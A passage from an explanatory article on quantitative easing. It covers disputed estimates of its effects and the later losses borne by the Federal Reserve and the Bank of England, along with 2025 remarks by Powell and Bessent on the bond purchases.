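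The reply is persuasive, since the largest estimates are those a biased researcher would produce. But the gap is not evidence of which group is closer to the truth. Central bank economists may know more about how the purchases worked, and academics have their own incentives, including the attention from contradicting a central bank. A cautious reader would give less weight to the highest estimates without assuming that the purchases had no effect.

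### The bill arrives later

For more than a decade QE made money for governments, because the bonds paid more interest than the central banks paid on reserves. The Fed sent the US Treasury nearly $100 billion for 2014. During the pandemic the Fed bought far more, and its total holdings reached almost $9 trillion in 2022. It then raised rates sharply to fight inflation and had to pay banks more on their reserves than it earned on its bonds. It lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024. The Fed doesn't need a bailout to cover such losses, but it stops most payments to the Treasury until later earnings have covered the losses.

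The British Treasury had agreed to cover the Bank of England's losses directly. The Treasury received about £124 billion of profits up to 2022 and has since paid much of that back. Official projections in 2025 implied an eventual net loss of over £100 billion. So at least one assumption in Eggertsson and Woodford's proof, that the central bank's losses reach taxpayers, was realistic.

These losses overstate the cost of the policy if it also raised output and tax revenue, but whether it did depends on the disputed estimates above. The losses came mostly from the pandemic purchases, so they are a poor guide to whether the Fed should have bought bonds in 2008. In an October 2025 speech, Powell defended the purchases made in March 2020, when the bond market was close to breaking down, but conceded that, with hindsight, the Fed could and perhaps should have stopped buying sooner. The month before,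 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had argued that years of purchases had favored people who already owned assets, and that the Fed should use them only in true emergencies.
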